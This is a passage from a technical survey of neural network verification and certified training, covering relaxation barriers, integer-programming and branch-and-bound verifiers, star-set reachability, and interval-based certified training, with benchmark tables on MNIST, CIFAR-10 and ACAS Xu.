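In the first four rows, the best linear program proves up to 10 percentage points more of the images robust than the fast method does, but a much larger gap remains between the share it proves robust and the share that withstands the attack. For the ordinary network at ε = 0.03, adversarial examples missed by the attack can't explain the whole gap, because an exact method that splits the problem into cases proved 51.3% of the images robust within an hour each. At least 17% of the test images were therefore robust even though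 no relaxation of single neurons could prove it.

The last row differs because that network's training took the bounds into account. For such networks the fast method comes close to the exact result, and Salman and colleagues concluded that the barrier need not matter if one can choose how to train the network. This dependence on training also makes it hard to compare published results for different networks, such as DeepZ's 97% at ε = 0.1 and CROWN's much smaller radii.

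A second experiment measured the largest radius each method could prove, using only ten images from each dataset because it required so much computation. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack needed changes 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius the best linear program could prove. On CIFAR-10, the factor was between 1.5 and 2.

The toy network has the same problem. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both z₁ and z₂ equal 1, so the real network outputs 1 + 1 = 2. But the triangle allows each ReLU to output up to ½ · 1 + 1 = 1.5, so the linear program reaches 3. Even solving the linear program exactly therefore gives no better bound than backward substitution.

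The value 1.5 arises because a convex relaxation also contains weighted averages of real behaviours. For the first ReLU, the point with input 1 and output 1.5 is an average of two cases: z₁ = 2, with output 2 and weight ¾, and z₁ = −2, with output 0 and weight ¼. The second ReLU reaches 1.5 in the same way, using z₂. For a single average of real inputs to produce both values, z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 2 would each need a weight of ¾, so some input would have to satisfy both. No input does, but the linear program allows the combination because it constrains each ReLU separately.

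### Several neurons at once

One way past the barrier is to relax several ReLUs together, as Gagandeep Singh and colleagues did in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019). For the toy network, the pairs (z₁, z₂) lie in the diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). At these corners the sum of the two ReLUs is 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the linear function 1 + ½(z₁ + z₂) takes the same four values. Because the sum of the ReLUs is convex, it can't exceed this function anywhere in the diamond:

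ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ 1 + ½(z₁ + z₂) = 1 + x₁ ≤ 2

Adding this single constraint to the linear program lowers its optimum from 3 to the true maximum of 2. The separate upper lines gave an upper bound of x₁ + 2, so the joint constraint is tighter by 1 at every input.

Another way is to keep the neurons separate but look at each neuron's individual inputs instead of only their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a relaxation of this kind. In the toy network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂, since x₁ never exceeds 1 and 1 + x₂ is never negative. Similarly, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. These two bounds add up to 2, so this method also finds the exact maximum. In the paper's experiments on larger networks, a fast algorithm based on the tighter relaxation gave better results than the best linear program with triangles.

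Neither approach removes the trade-off between speed and precision. A joint relaxation of k unstable neurons has to account for up to 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, so the groups have to stay small. A verifier also has to choose which neurons to relax together, and 100 unstable neurons already form 4,950 possible pairs. The tightest joint relaxation of the whole network would give exact bounds, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* notes that finding it is no easier than the original verification problem.

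## Exact answers by integer programming and case splitting, 2017 to 2020

The bounds in the previous section take little time to compute, but they leave many true properties undecided because a relaxation mixes cases that cannot occur together. An exact verifier has to separate these cases.

The layer-by-layer method of Huang, Kwiatkowska, Wang and Wu (2017) was an early attempt at exhaustive search on image classifiers, but it checks only a finite set of points in the box around an image. If the class changes between those points, the search can miss an adversarial example and report that the network is robust. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) therefore list the method as unsound in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*.

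ReLU networks allow an exhaustive search without such gaps, because the possible sign combinations of the ReLUs' inputs divide the whole box into finitely many cases.

### A switch for each ReLU

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such a variable can act as a switch between the two cases of a ReLU. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe a ReLU with input z and output a, where z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, by these constraints:

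a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), δ is 0 or 1

If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes a ≤ 0, so a = 0. If δ = 1, the fourth becomes a ≤ z, so a = z. In each case the other upper limit has no effect, because z always lies between l and u. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

In the toy network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons. The program is to maximise a₁ + a₂ with both inputs between −1 and 1, z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and

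a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ z₁, a₁ ≤ 2δ₁, a₁ ≤ z₁ + 2(1 − δ₁)

a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ z₂, a₂ ≤ 2δ₂, a₂ ≤ z₂ + 2(1 − δ₂)

Its optimum is the true maximum, 2. If δ₁ and δ₂ could take any value between 0 and 1, the optimum would be 3, the same as with Planet's triangle relaxation. Tjeng and colleagues point out that dropping the whole-number requirement always turns the encoding into this relaxation.

The program is correct for any l and u that enclose z, but loose limits make it much harder to solve. With limits of −100 and 100 instead of −2 and 2, the toy network's exact optimum would still be 2, but the optimum without the whole-number requirement would rise from 3 to 101. Solvers start by dropping that requirement, so they would have to try many more settings of the switches before ruling anything out. Tight limits can also show that a ReLU's input never changes sign, in which case the ReLU needs no switch.

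### The first exact robustness figures for MNIST

Tjeng and colleagues built a verifier, MIPVerify, that spends most of its effort finding good values for l and u. It starts with intervals and solves linear programs only for neurons whose sign the intervals don't determine. It computes the limits for the box around one image rather than for all possible images, and it keeps l and u separate, whereas several earlier programs used the larger of the two magnitudes for both. To measure what each step contributes, Tjeng and colleagues removed the steps one at a time and verified an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1.

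| Version | Average seconds per image |
| --- | --- |
| Complete MIPVerify | 3.5 |
| Linear programs for all limits, without intervals first | 7.8 |
| Limits that hold for all possible images | 58 |
| The same size for l and u | 4,598 |

MIPVerify was also 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at finding the nearest adversarial example on small MNIST networks. Tjeng and colleagues took the Reluplex times from another paper, so differences between computers may account for some of this speedup. On the same networks, the best radius that fast bounds had proved was less than half the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example.

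They then computed the exact adversarial error of whole classifiers, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unaltered or after some change within ε. The table covers four networks of the 4,804-ReLU design, each trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds for the ε shown.

| ε | Error on unchanged images | Error under attack | Exact adversarial error | Earlier upper limit |
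| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

The attack, projected gradient descent, found 411 of the 438 failures among the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.1, and MIPVerify proved the network robust on the other 9,562 images. At ε = 0.4 the attack missed a fifth of the failures. It was most likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example lay almost at distance ε, so a network could look robust against this attack if many of its adversarial examples lay just inside that distance.

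Verifying the full test set took about ten hours on eight processors. Verification time depended more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the total number. The network trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds had 121 unstable ReLUs on average and took 3.5 seconds per image. A network with the same 4,804 ReLUs, trained on adversarial examples, had 546 unstable ones on average and took 136 seconds. A network with only 500 ReLUs took 312 seconds per image because 298 of them were unstable, and so many runs reached the time limit that its adversarial error could only be narrowed to between 14% and 31%. Setting the smallest 80% of the weights in its hidden layer and the smallest 25% in its output layer to zero cut the timeouts from 16% of images to 3%, while the error on unchanged images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

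The largest network had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. With ε = 8/255, MIPVerify settled all but 0.31% of the test images, taking an average of 15 seconds each. But the network classified only 27% of unchanged photographs correctly, and fewer than 2% of its ReLUs were unstable. A complete verifier can therefore handle 100,000 ReLUs under favourable conditions, but accurate networks of that size may still be hard to verify.

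Integer programming is still used for smaller networks. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, combines it with tight limits from linear bounds.

### Branch and bound

Integer-programming solvers rely on branch and bound, a general method that dates from 1960. In 2017, Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are also versions of it.

To prove that the toy network's output y never exceeds 2.5, the method keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole input square. It then repeats these steps:

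1. Take a case from the list and compute an upper bound on y for the inputs in it.
2. If the bound is at most 2.5, drop the case. This is known as pruning.
3. Otherwise, run the network on one or more inputs from the case. If y exceeds 2.5 for any of them, that input is a counterexample and the search ends.
4. If not, split the case into smaller ones and add them to the list.

When the list is empty, the property holds. A verifier of this kind needs a bounding method for step 1, a branching rule for step 4, and a search strategy for choosing the next case.

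Here is the search with linear bounds, splitting on the sign of a neuron's input:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value of the bound | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole square | ½z₁ + ½z₂ + 2 | 3 | Split on z₁ |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | ½z₂ + 1 | 2 | Proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | z₁ + ½z₂ + 1 | 3 | Split on z₂ |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | z₁ | 2 | Proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ | 2 | Proved |

When z₁ is negative, the first ReLU outputs zero, and the bound on the second is enough for a proof. When z₁ is positive, the bound still reaches 3, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. There z₂ is 0, so the second ReLU outputs 0, but its upper line allows 1. Splitting on z₂ removes this error. The proof needs only three cases, although the network has four activation patterns, because the case z₁ ≤ 0 needs no second split. The saving is much greater in larger networks. Pruning a case after ten splits in a 300-ReLU network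 eliminates up to 2²⁹⁰ patterns at once.

In the integer program, the case z₁ ≤ 0 corresponds to δ₁ = 0 and the case z₁ ≥ 0 to δ₁ = 1. Reluplex and Planet also split on neurons, but they use different relaxations and choose the next neuron differently. Bunel and colleagues described these solvers as one algorithm, which let them change one part at a time and measure the effect. For example, Planet computes l and u once at the start. A version that recomputed them after each split, but kept the triangle relaxation and still split on neurons, did much better on the ACAS Xu networks.

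### Splitting the inputs

A verifier can also split the input box. If we cut the toy network's square at x₁ = 0, the linear bound is 4/3 on the left half, which proves the property there, and 8/3 on the right half, which does not. Cutting the right half again at x₁ = ½ gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so three boxes complete the proof. If we cut the original square at x₂ = 0 instead, the bound is 8/3 on both halves and neither is proved, so it matters which input the verifier splits.

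Splitting the inputs also has trouble with properties that hold without any margin. With these linear bounds, it would never prove that y ≤ 2, because z₂ takes both signs in any box around the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, however small, and the bound stays slightly above 2. Splitting on the neurons, into the three cases in the table, proves y ≤ 2 exactly.

The method suits the ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs. Halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes, and the smaller ranges tighten the limits on neurons in all layers. For an MNIST image, halving each pixel's range once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. After 20 successive cuts, which can produce a million boxes, at least 764 of the 784 pixels in each box would still have their full range.

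*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presented ReluVal, which splits the inputs. ReluVal describes each neuron by a linear formula in the network's inputs where it can, so that terms can cancel as they do in backward substitution. When a ReLU is unstable, ReluVal replaces the neuron's formula with a plain interval, so the first bound it computes on the toy network would be 4.

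If the bounds do not settle the property, ReluVal tests the midpoint of the box for a counterexample, then halves the box along the input with the greatest estimated influence on the output. The estimate uses the width of the input's range and how fast the output can change with that input. If the output only rises or only falls as an input grows, ReluVal needs to check only the two ends of that input's range. The boxes are independent, so many processor cores can work on them at once.

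The same team's next verifier, Neurify, replaces the plain interval at an unstable ReLU with two parallel lines, much like the bands in the previous section. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) compares Neurify with ReluVal and Reluplex on the ten ACAS Xu properties. The table gives the total time in seconds for each property.

| Property | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify |
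| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | more than 443,560 | 14,603 | 459 |
| 2 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 |
| 3 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 601 |
| 4 | 13,920 | 442 | 55 |
| 5 | 23,213 | 217 | 21 |
| 6 | 220,331 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 7 | more than 86,400 | 9,240 | 564 |
| 8 | 43,200 | 40 | 33 |
| 9 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 921 |
| 10 | 23,683 | 11 | 1.2 |

Neurify needed less than eight minutes for property 1 on all 45 networks, and it settled property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. The speed-up over Reluplex varied too much between properties for an average to be useful. ReluVal was thousands of times as fast on property 6 but only 5% faster on property 2. ReluVal and Neurify both round every bound outward so that floating-point errors cannot make it too tight. Wang and colleagues found that Reluplex had reported false counterexamples for property 2 on two networks because of rounding.

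ReluVal also found more real counterexamples than Carlini and Wagner's strong attack. Of 40 ACAS Xu properties that the networks violate, the attack found violations of 24 when started from 50 random inputs, while ReluVal found violations of all 40. ReluVal can also show where a property fails. For one encounter in which the network should advise a strong right turn at any distance from 400 to 10,000 feet, it found no violation below 6,402 feet.

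Bunel and colleagues tested a more careful way to choose which input to split. For each of the five inputs, their program quickly estimates the bounds that would result from halving its range, then halves the one with the best estimate. With an hour per property, it solved 98.4% of 188 ACAS Xu problems, compared with 79.3% for Reluplex in two hours. The comparison somewhat favours the new program, because Reluplex used a different linear-programming solver that may have been slower. The choice of cut mattered more than the decision to split inputs. A simpler program that always halved the longest side of the input box examined about ten times as many cases, and it did only slightly better than one that split on neurons.

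### Splitting the neurons of image classifiers

For images, Neurify splits on the unstable neuron with the most influence on the output and gives the two cases to a linear-programming solver. Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 MNIST images with a network of 4,804 ReLUs. With ε = 5, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255, the linear bounds alone left 58 images undecided, and splitting reduced this to 12. With ε = 10, splitting helped much less, and 90 images remained undecided.

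Neurify was also tested on a network of 10,276 ReLUs that steers a car from camera images. The goal was to prove that the steering angle stays within 30 degrees of its original value. With ε = 1, Neurify proved this for five of ten images and ran out of time on the rest. With ε = 2, it proved it for one image and found counterexamples for two. With ε = 5, it proved it for none and found counterexamples for seven. Few verifiers of the time could handle a network of this size, but the proofs covered only very small changes to the image.

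Bunel and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing which neuron to split on. The upper line of an unstable ReLU is furthest from the true graph at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). The rule weights this gap by the neuron's estimated effect on the output, adds a term for its bias, and picks the neuron with the highest score. One backward pass gives all the scores, so the choice takes little time.

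They tested the rule on two MNIST networks, with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs, for ε between 0.11 and 0.175. Reluplex, Planet and Neurify solved none of the easy problems within 100 seconds, and the program that chose its input cuts carefully solved only a few. The new neuron rule gave the best results overall, although an integer-programming solver did slightly better on the hardest problems for the smaller network.

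Tighter bounds did not help when they took too long to compute. A verifier that used linear programs to recompute every neuron's bounds after each split solved none of the problems on these networks, although the approach had worked well on ACAS Xu. Solving even one linear program per case took more than two seconds on the larger network, which left time for fewer than 2,000 cases in an hour. Bunel and colleagues identified these linear programs as the main obstacle to verifying larger networks.

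### Computing every possible output

Branch and bound stops examining a case as soon as its bound is good enough. Another kind of exact verifier computes the full set of outputs before comparing it with the property. Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues did this with star sets, which they implemented in the tool *NNV* (2020). Like a zonotope, a star set contains points formed by adding a weighted sum of vectors to a centre, but the weights may be subject to any linear constraints.

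In the toy network, the pairs (z₁, z₂) form the star

(z₁, z₂) = α₁·(1, 1) + α₂·(1, −1), with α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1

A weighted sum of neurons changes only the centre and the vectors, which takes little computation. An unstable ReLU splits the star in two. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) explains that the half with negative input gets the value zero in that coordinate, and the half with positive input stays as it is. For the first ReLU, the negative half has the extra constraint α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, and the first number in each vector becomes zero. After both ReLUs there are four stars, one for each triangle of the input square, and together they give the exact output range of 0 to 2.

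According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), exact analysis with star sets was on average almost 19 times as fast as Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, and over 70 times as fast as Tran and colleagues' earlier method, which used general polyhedra.

The drawback is that this approach must compute every region, including those that a rough bound would rule out. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), which describes another exact method, reports that star sets worked efficiently on properties 3 and 4, which have small input sets. On property 1, the paper's own method was slower than ReluVal because the large input set contains so many linear regions. But the full set of outputs can be reused, so the results for property 1 also served for property 2, which has the same inputs.

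*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) made the exact method much faster, and its techniques became the basis of the tool nnenum. On the harder benchmark problems, the improved method was often faster than verifiers that start with an over-approximation and refine it.

No complete method is best on every network. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) tested five CPU-based verifiers, including nnenum, Neurify and Marabou, on 2,500 robustness problems for MNIST networks with ReLUs, all with ε = 0.012. Of these problems, 1,913 were solved by at least one verifier, but only 42 by all five. On CIFAR-10 networks, 972 of 2,500 problems were solved by at least one verifier, and none by all five.

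## Training networks so that they can be proved robust, 2018 to 2026

How long a proof takes depends on both the verifier and how the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues, for example, verified an MNIST network far more quickly after training with Wong and Kolter's bounds than after training on adversarial examples. Certified training makes use of this difference by adjusting the weights so that a verifier can prove the network robust on as many inputs as possible.

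### Why resisting attacks is not enough

After ordinary training, many images have adversarial examples within ε, so the robustness property is false for them. For other images the property is true, but many ReLUs are unstable, which makes the bounds loose and leaves a verifier with too many cases to check.

Adversarial training helps networks withstand attacks. At each step, an attack such as projected gradient descent alters the training images by up to ε, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network this way on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. The network classified 88.23% of the unaltered test images correctly, and 73.26% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. But a complete verifier with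 up to ten minutes per image could prove robustness for just 1.2% of the first 500 test images. With ε = 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.62%, and the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the 500 images.

The same gap appears even on MNIST. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods, includes an adversarially trained network on which 98.97% of test images withstood attack at ε = 0.1. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images and proved none of them robust. The attacks may have missed adversarial examples for some of these networks' images, but timeouts probably account for most of the gap. Adversarial training lowers the loss at one point in each box but doesn't reward stable ReLUs or tight bounds.

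### The worst output that the bounds allow

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. Let mᵢ be the margin by which the right class outscores class i. The loss for one image is then

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ))

where the sum runs over all the wrong classes. The loss falls as any margin grows. For robustness, one would like to minimise the largest loss anywhere in the box around the image:

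minimise the average of max L(x′) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Finding this maximum exactly is as hard as verification, and training would have to do it for every image at every step. An attack gives a loss L_adv that is at most the true maximum. Bound propagation gives one that is at least as large. If it guarantees that margin i is never below gᵢ in the whole box, then

L_adv ≤ max L(x′) ≤ L_ver = log(1 + Σ exp(−gᵢ))

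Certified training minimises L_ver, the loss at the worst output that the bounds allow. Suppose there is only one wrong class. The margin is 3 on the original image and 1 at the worst point an attack finds, and the bounds guarantee only that it is at least −2. The corresponding losses are 0.05, 0.31 and 2.13. The true worst-case loss is between 0.31 and 2.13, and L_ver is 2.13.

Gradient descent can raise the guaranteed margins just as it raises ordinary margins, because both are functions of the weights. If L_ver falls below log 2, about 0.69, every gᵢ must be positive, and the training computation has proved the network robust for that image. Test images still need their own proofs, so researchers run a verifier on them after training.

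### Interval training and its schedule

Any sound bounds could supply the gᵢ. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used plain intervals, which need the least computation.

At the start of training, intervals are almost useless. A neuron with 1,000 inputs and weights of 0.03 or −0.03 turns an uncertainty of ±0.01 in each input into ±0.3, which is 30 times as large. Three such layers can magnify it 27,000 times. To keep training stable, Gowal and colleagues introduced the certified loss gradually. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the usual schedule:

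1. In the warm-up, the network trains on the ordinary loss for a few epochs, or passes through the training data.
2. In the ramp-up, ε rises from 0 to its final value, originally over hundreds of epochs. The loss is κL + (1 − κ)L_ver, and κ falls from 1 to 0.
3. The network then trains with the full ε.

In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the ramp-up by choosing smaller starting weights, which keep the intervals from growing too wide, and by normalising the values before each ReLU. Later schedules raise ε exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that, so it stays small for longer. Training with a larger ε than the one used for testing also sometimes helps.

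### Why the loosest bounds train the best networks

Training with intervals has usually produced better networks than training with tighter bounds, even though intervals are the loosest of the common bounds. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, combined the linear bounds of CROWN with intervals, but shifted towards pure intervals during the ramp-up. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training with tighter relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with intervals.

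One explanation, credited to Jovanović and colleagues, is that tighter bounds are harder to optimise because they can jump when the weights change slightly. In the toy network, slopes 0 and 1 tie for the lower line that CROWN draws for each ReLU, so a tiny change in the weights can switch both lines from one slope to the other and make the lower bound on y jump between 0 and −2. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights.

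A second explanation is that training makes the intervals tight. In the toy network they are loose because z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ reach their maxima at different corners. If training changed z₂ to x₁ + x₂, both neurons would peak at the same corner and the interval bound would be exact, but the network would compute a different function. Interval training favors weights that make the neurons' worst cases coincide, which limits what the network can represent.

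Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured this effect as tightness, the size of the smallest box that contains the outputs divided by the size of the box that intervals give. They trained small CIFAR-10 networks with ε from 0.00001 to 0.05. With interval training, tightness rose with ε to as much as 0.98, which is nearly exact, but standard accuracy, the share of unchanged test images classified correctly, fell severely. For ε up to 0.005, certified accuracy also fell, so the loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of tighter bounds. From 0.01 upwards, the extra tightness raised certified accuracy.

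This account implies that intervals are a good way to train a network but not the best way to verify it afterwards. It also suggests that pure interval training constrains the network more than necessary when ε is small.

### Mixing attacks and bounds

Later methods relax the certified loss and rely more on a complete verifier. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced SABR, which propagates intervals for only a small part of the box. An attack first finds a point with a high loss. SABR then places a smaller box of radius τε around that point, with τ between 0 and 1, and moves it if necessary to keep it inside the original box. It computes the loss from the interval bounds on this smaller box.

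The result is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, since a worse point may lie outside the small box. Training can still use any loss that produces a good network, since the later proof is valid as long as the verifier is sound.

In its original experiments, SABR reached a certified accuracy of 62.8% at ε = 2/255, compared with 52.9% for interval training and 54.0% for CROWN-IBP. Earlier methods that combined attacks and bounds came close at this radius, but at 8/255 they reached only 27.5% and 27.9%, compared with 35.1% for SABR. Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.182 on a four-layer network trained with SABR at 2/255, which means its intervals were far from exact, although the network was still easy enough to verify.

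MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues published in 2024, is simpler still. It takes a weighted average of the two losses:

L_MTL-IBP = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_ver

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives interval training. In the example above, α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 2.13 = 0.49. Even a small α can raise the loss substantially, because L_ver is often much larger than L_adv.

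Melis and colleagues varied the weight α in a similar loss from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, standard accuracy and resistance to attacks rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once α was too small to keep the network verifiable.

Two methods from 2026 add distillation, in which a student network learns partly by imitating a teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same design, accurate but almost impossible to verify. In De Palma's CC-Dist, the student imitates the values that the teacher feeds into its last layer. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, it imitates the teacher's output probabilities, even when an attack has altered the student's input. On CIFAR-10, the teacher had a certified accuracy of 1.2%, and De Palma's student reached 64.4% on the same 500 images. The student's standard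 accuracy was 81.55%, about seven points below the teacher's.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table shows standard and certified accuracy, in percent, from 2018 to 2026. The 2018 figures come from Gowal and colleagues. Kaulen and colleagues collected the 2020 to 2024 figures from the original papers. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six training runs. The last row describes networks that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP for a VNN-COMP benchmark, as Ladner and colleagues report.

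| Year | Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Wong and Kolter's bounds | 68.3 | 53.9 | | |
| 2018 | Interval training | | | 49.5 | 32.0 |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 | 53.97 | 46.29 | 33.38 |
| 2021 | Interval training, improved by Shi and colleagues | 66.84 | 52.85 | 48.94 | 34.97 |
| 2022 | SABR | 79.24 | 62.84 | 52.38 | 35.13 |
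| 2024 | MTL-IBP | 80.11 | 63.24 | 53.35 | 35.44 |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | 81.59 | 64.43 | 55.18 | 35.05 |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP, benchmark networks | 83.54 | 66.04 | 57.19 | 35.49 |

At ε = 2/255, certified accuracy has risen by 12 points since 2018 and standard accuracy by 15. Most of the gain in certified accuracy came with SABR. At 8/255, standard accuracy has improved, but certified accuracy has risen by less than one point since 2021.

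### What the verifier leaves undecided

Kaulen's benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, draws its 60 problems from six such networks. Each is a standard or wider version of CNN-7, the seven-layer convolutional design that most of this research uses. Before choosing the problems, he ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones, which gives an upper limit on the share of images that are robust.

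| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard | Certified | Timed out | Certified or undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
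| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The 2,994 timeouts alone took more than 800 hours of computation. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it may be the more robust of the two, because the verifier left so many of its images undecided. A better verifier could raise the certified figures at this radius without a change in training. At 8/255 it could add at most 1.34 points, so any larger gain there has to come from better networks.

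### Comparing training methods fairly

Kaulen and colleagues argue that tables that give one result per method are misleading. Every method has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, and researchers have usually published one setting that compares well with earlier work. A fairer comparison uses the Pareto front, the set of results in which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling.

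They searched for these fronts automatically, training 300 networks for each method and benchmark. Fast incomplete verifiers estimated certified accuracy during the search, and α,β-CROWN then checked a selection of the best networks. Older methods improved considerably. At a radius of 2/255, CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy rose from 71.52% to 76.78% and its certified accuracy from 53.97% to 59.86%. Part of the apparent progress since 2020 therefore came from better tuning. SABR and MTL-IBP still did best at this radius, with SABR ahead on standard accuracy and MTL-IBP slightly ahead on certified accuracy.

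At a perturbation radius of 8/255, all four methods they compared, including plain interval training, contributed to the combined front. One of their interval-trained networks reached 52.59% standard and 35.09% certified accuracy, close to the published results of much newer methods. They concluded that progress at this radius has stalled.

Small differences between methods are also weak evidence that one is better. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, more than AD-CERT's lead over the published MTL-IBP result at 8/255. De Palma's six runs of CC-Dist at that radius averaged 35.05% certified accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.50, while the same method without distillation averaged 34.89%, ±0.39.

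More seriously, researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did so too, to make their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with validation images taken from the training set. The resulting fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always at 8/255. Published accuracies are therefore probably somewhat too high as estimates for new images, although each proof remains valid.

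Verification can take less time than it usually does. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged and reduced total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours. Kaulen and colleagues would like researchers to aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to prove robustness on a few more images.

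### The price in accuracy

A network with 57.19% standard accuracy misclassifies more than two in five unaltered photographs. De Palma's adversarially trained teacher for the same radius classified 78.16% correctly. Training for provable robustness, rather than only for resistance to known attacks, therefore lowers standard accuracy by about 21 points at ε = 8/255. The drop is smaller at 2/255. It also occurs on harder datasets. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with ε = 1/255, CC-Dist averaged 28.62% standard and 14.12% certified accuracy, while its teacher reached 40.30% standard accuracy.

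Theory partly explains this. The error of interval bounds grows with the depth of the network, and the regularisation that keeps them tight reduces accuracy. De Palma also cites work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, which suggests that some of the lost accuracy comes from using intervals rather than from requiring robustness. Researchers are still working on the optimisation problems that make tighter relaxations hard to train with.

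Wider networks help to some extent. In preliminary tests by Kaulen and colleagues at a radius of 2/255, a wide CNN-7 gave very strong results, although some smaller networks also appeared on the combined fronts. But among Kaulen's benchmark networks, the wide version more than doubled the number of timeouts at that radius.

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) introduced a different architecture, SortNet, in which no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. If every pixel changes by at most ε, each score changes by at most ε, so the margin between two scores changes by at most 2ε. A margin above 2ε therefore proves the prediction robust without a search. At 8/255, SortNet reached 54.84% standard accuracy, similar to the recent ReLU networks in the table, and 40.39% certified accuracy, well above all of them. At 2/255, it reached only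 56.94% certified accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius.

Extra training data raises certified accuracy a little further. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) added images from an image generator to the training data and raised SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 to 41.78%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and fewer real examples of each, the gain was much larger, from 9.2% to 17.28%.

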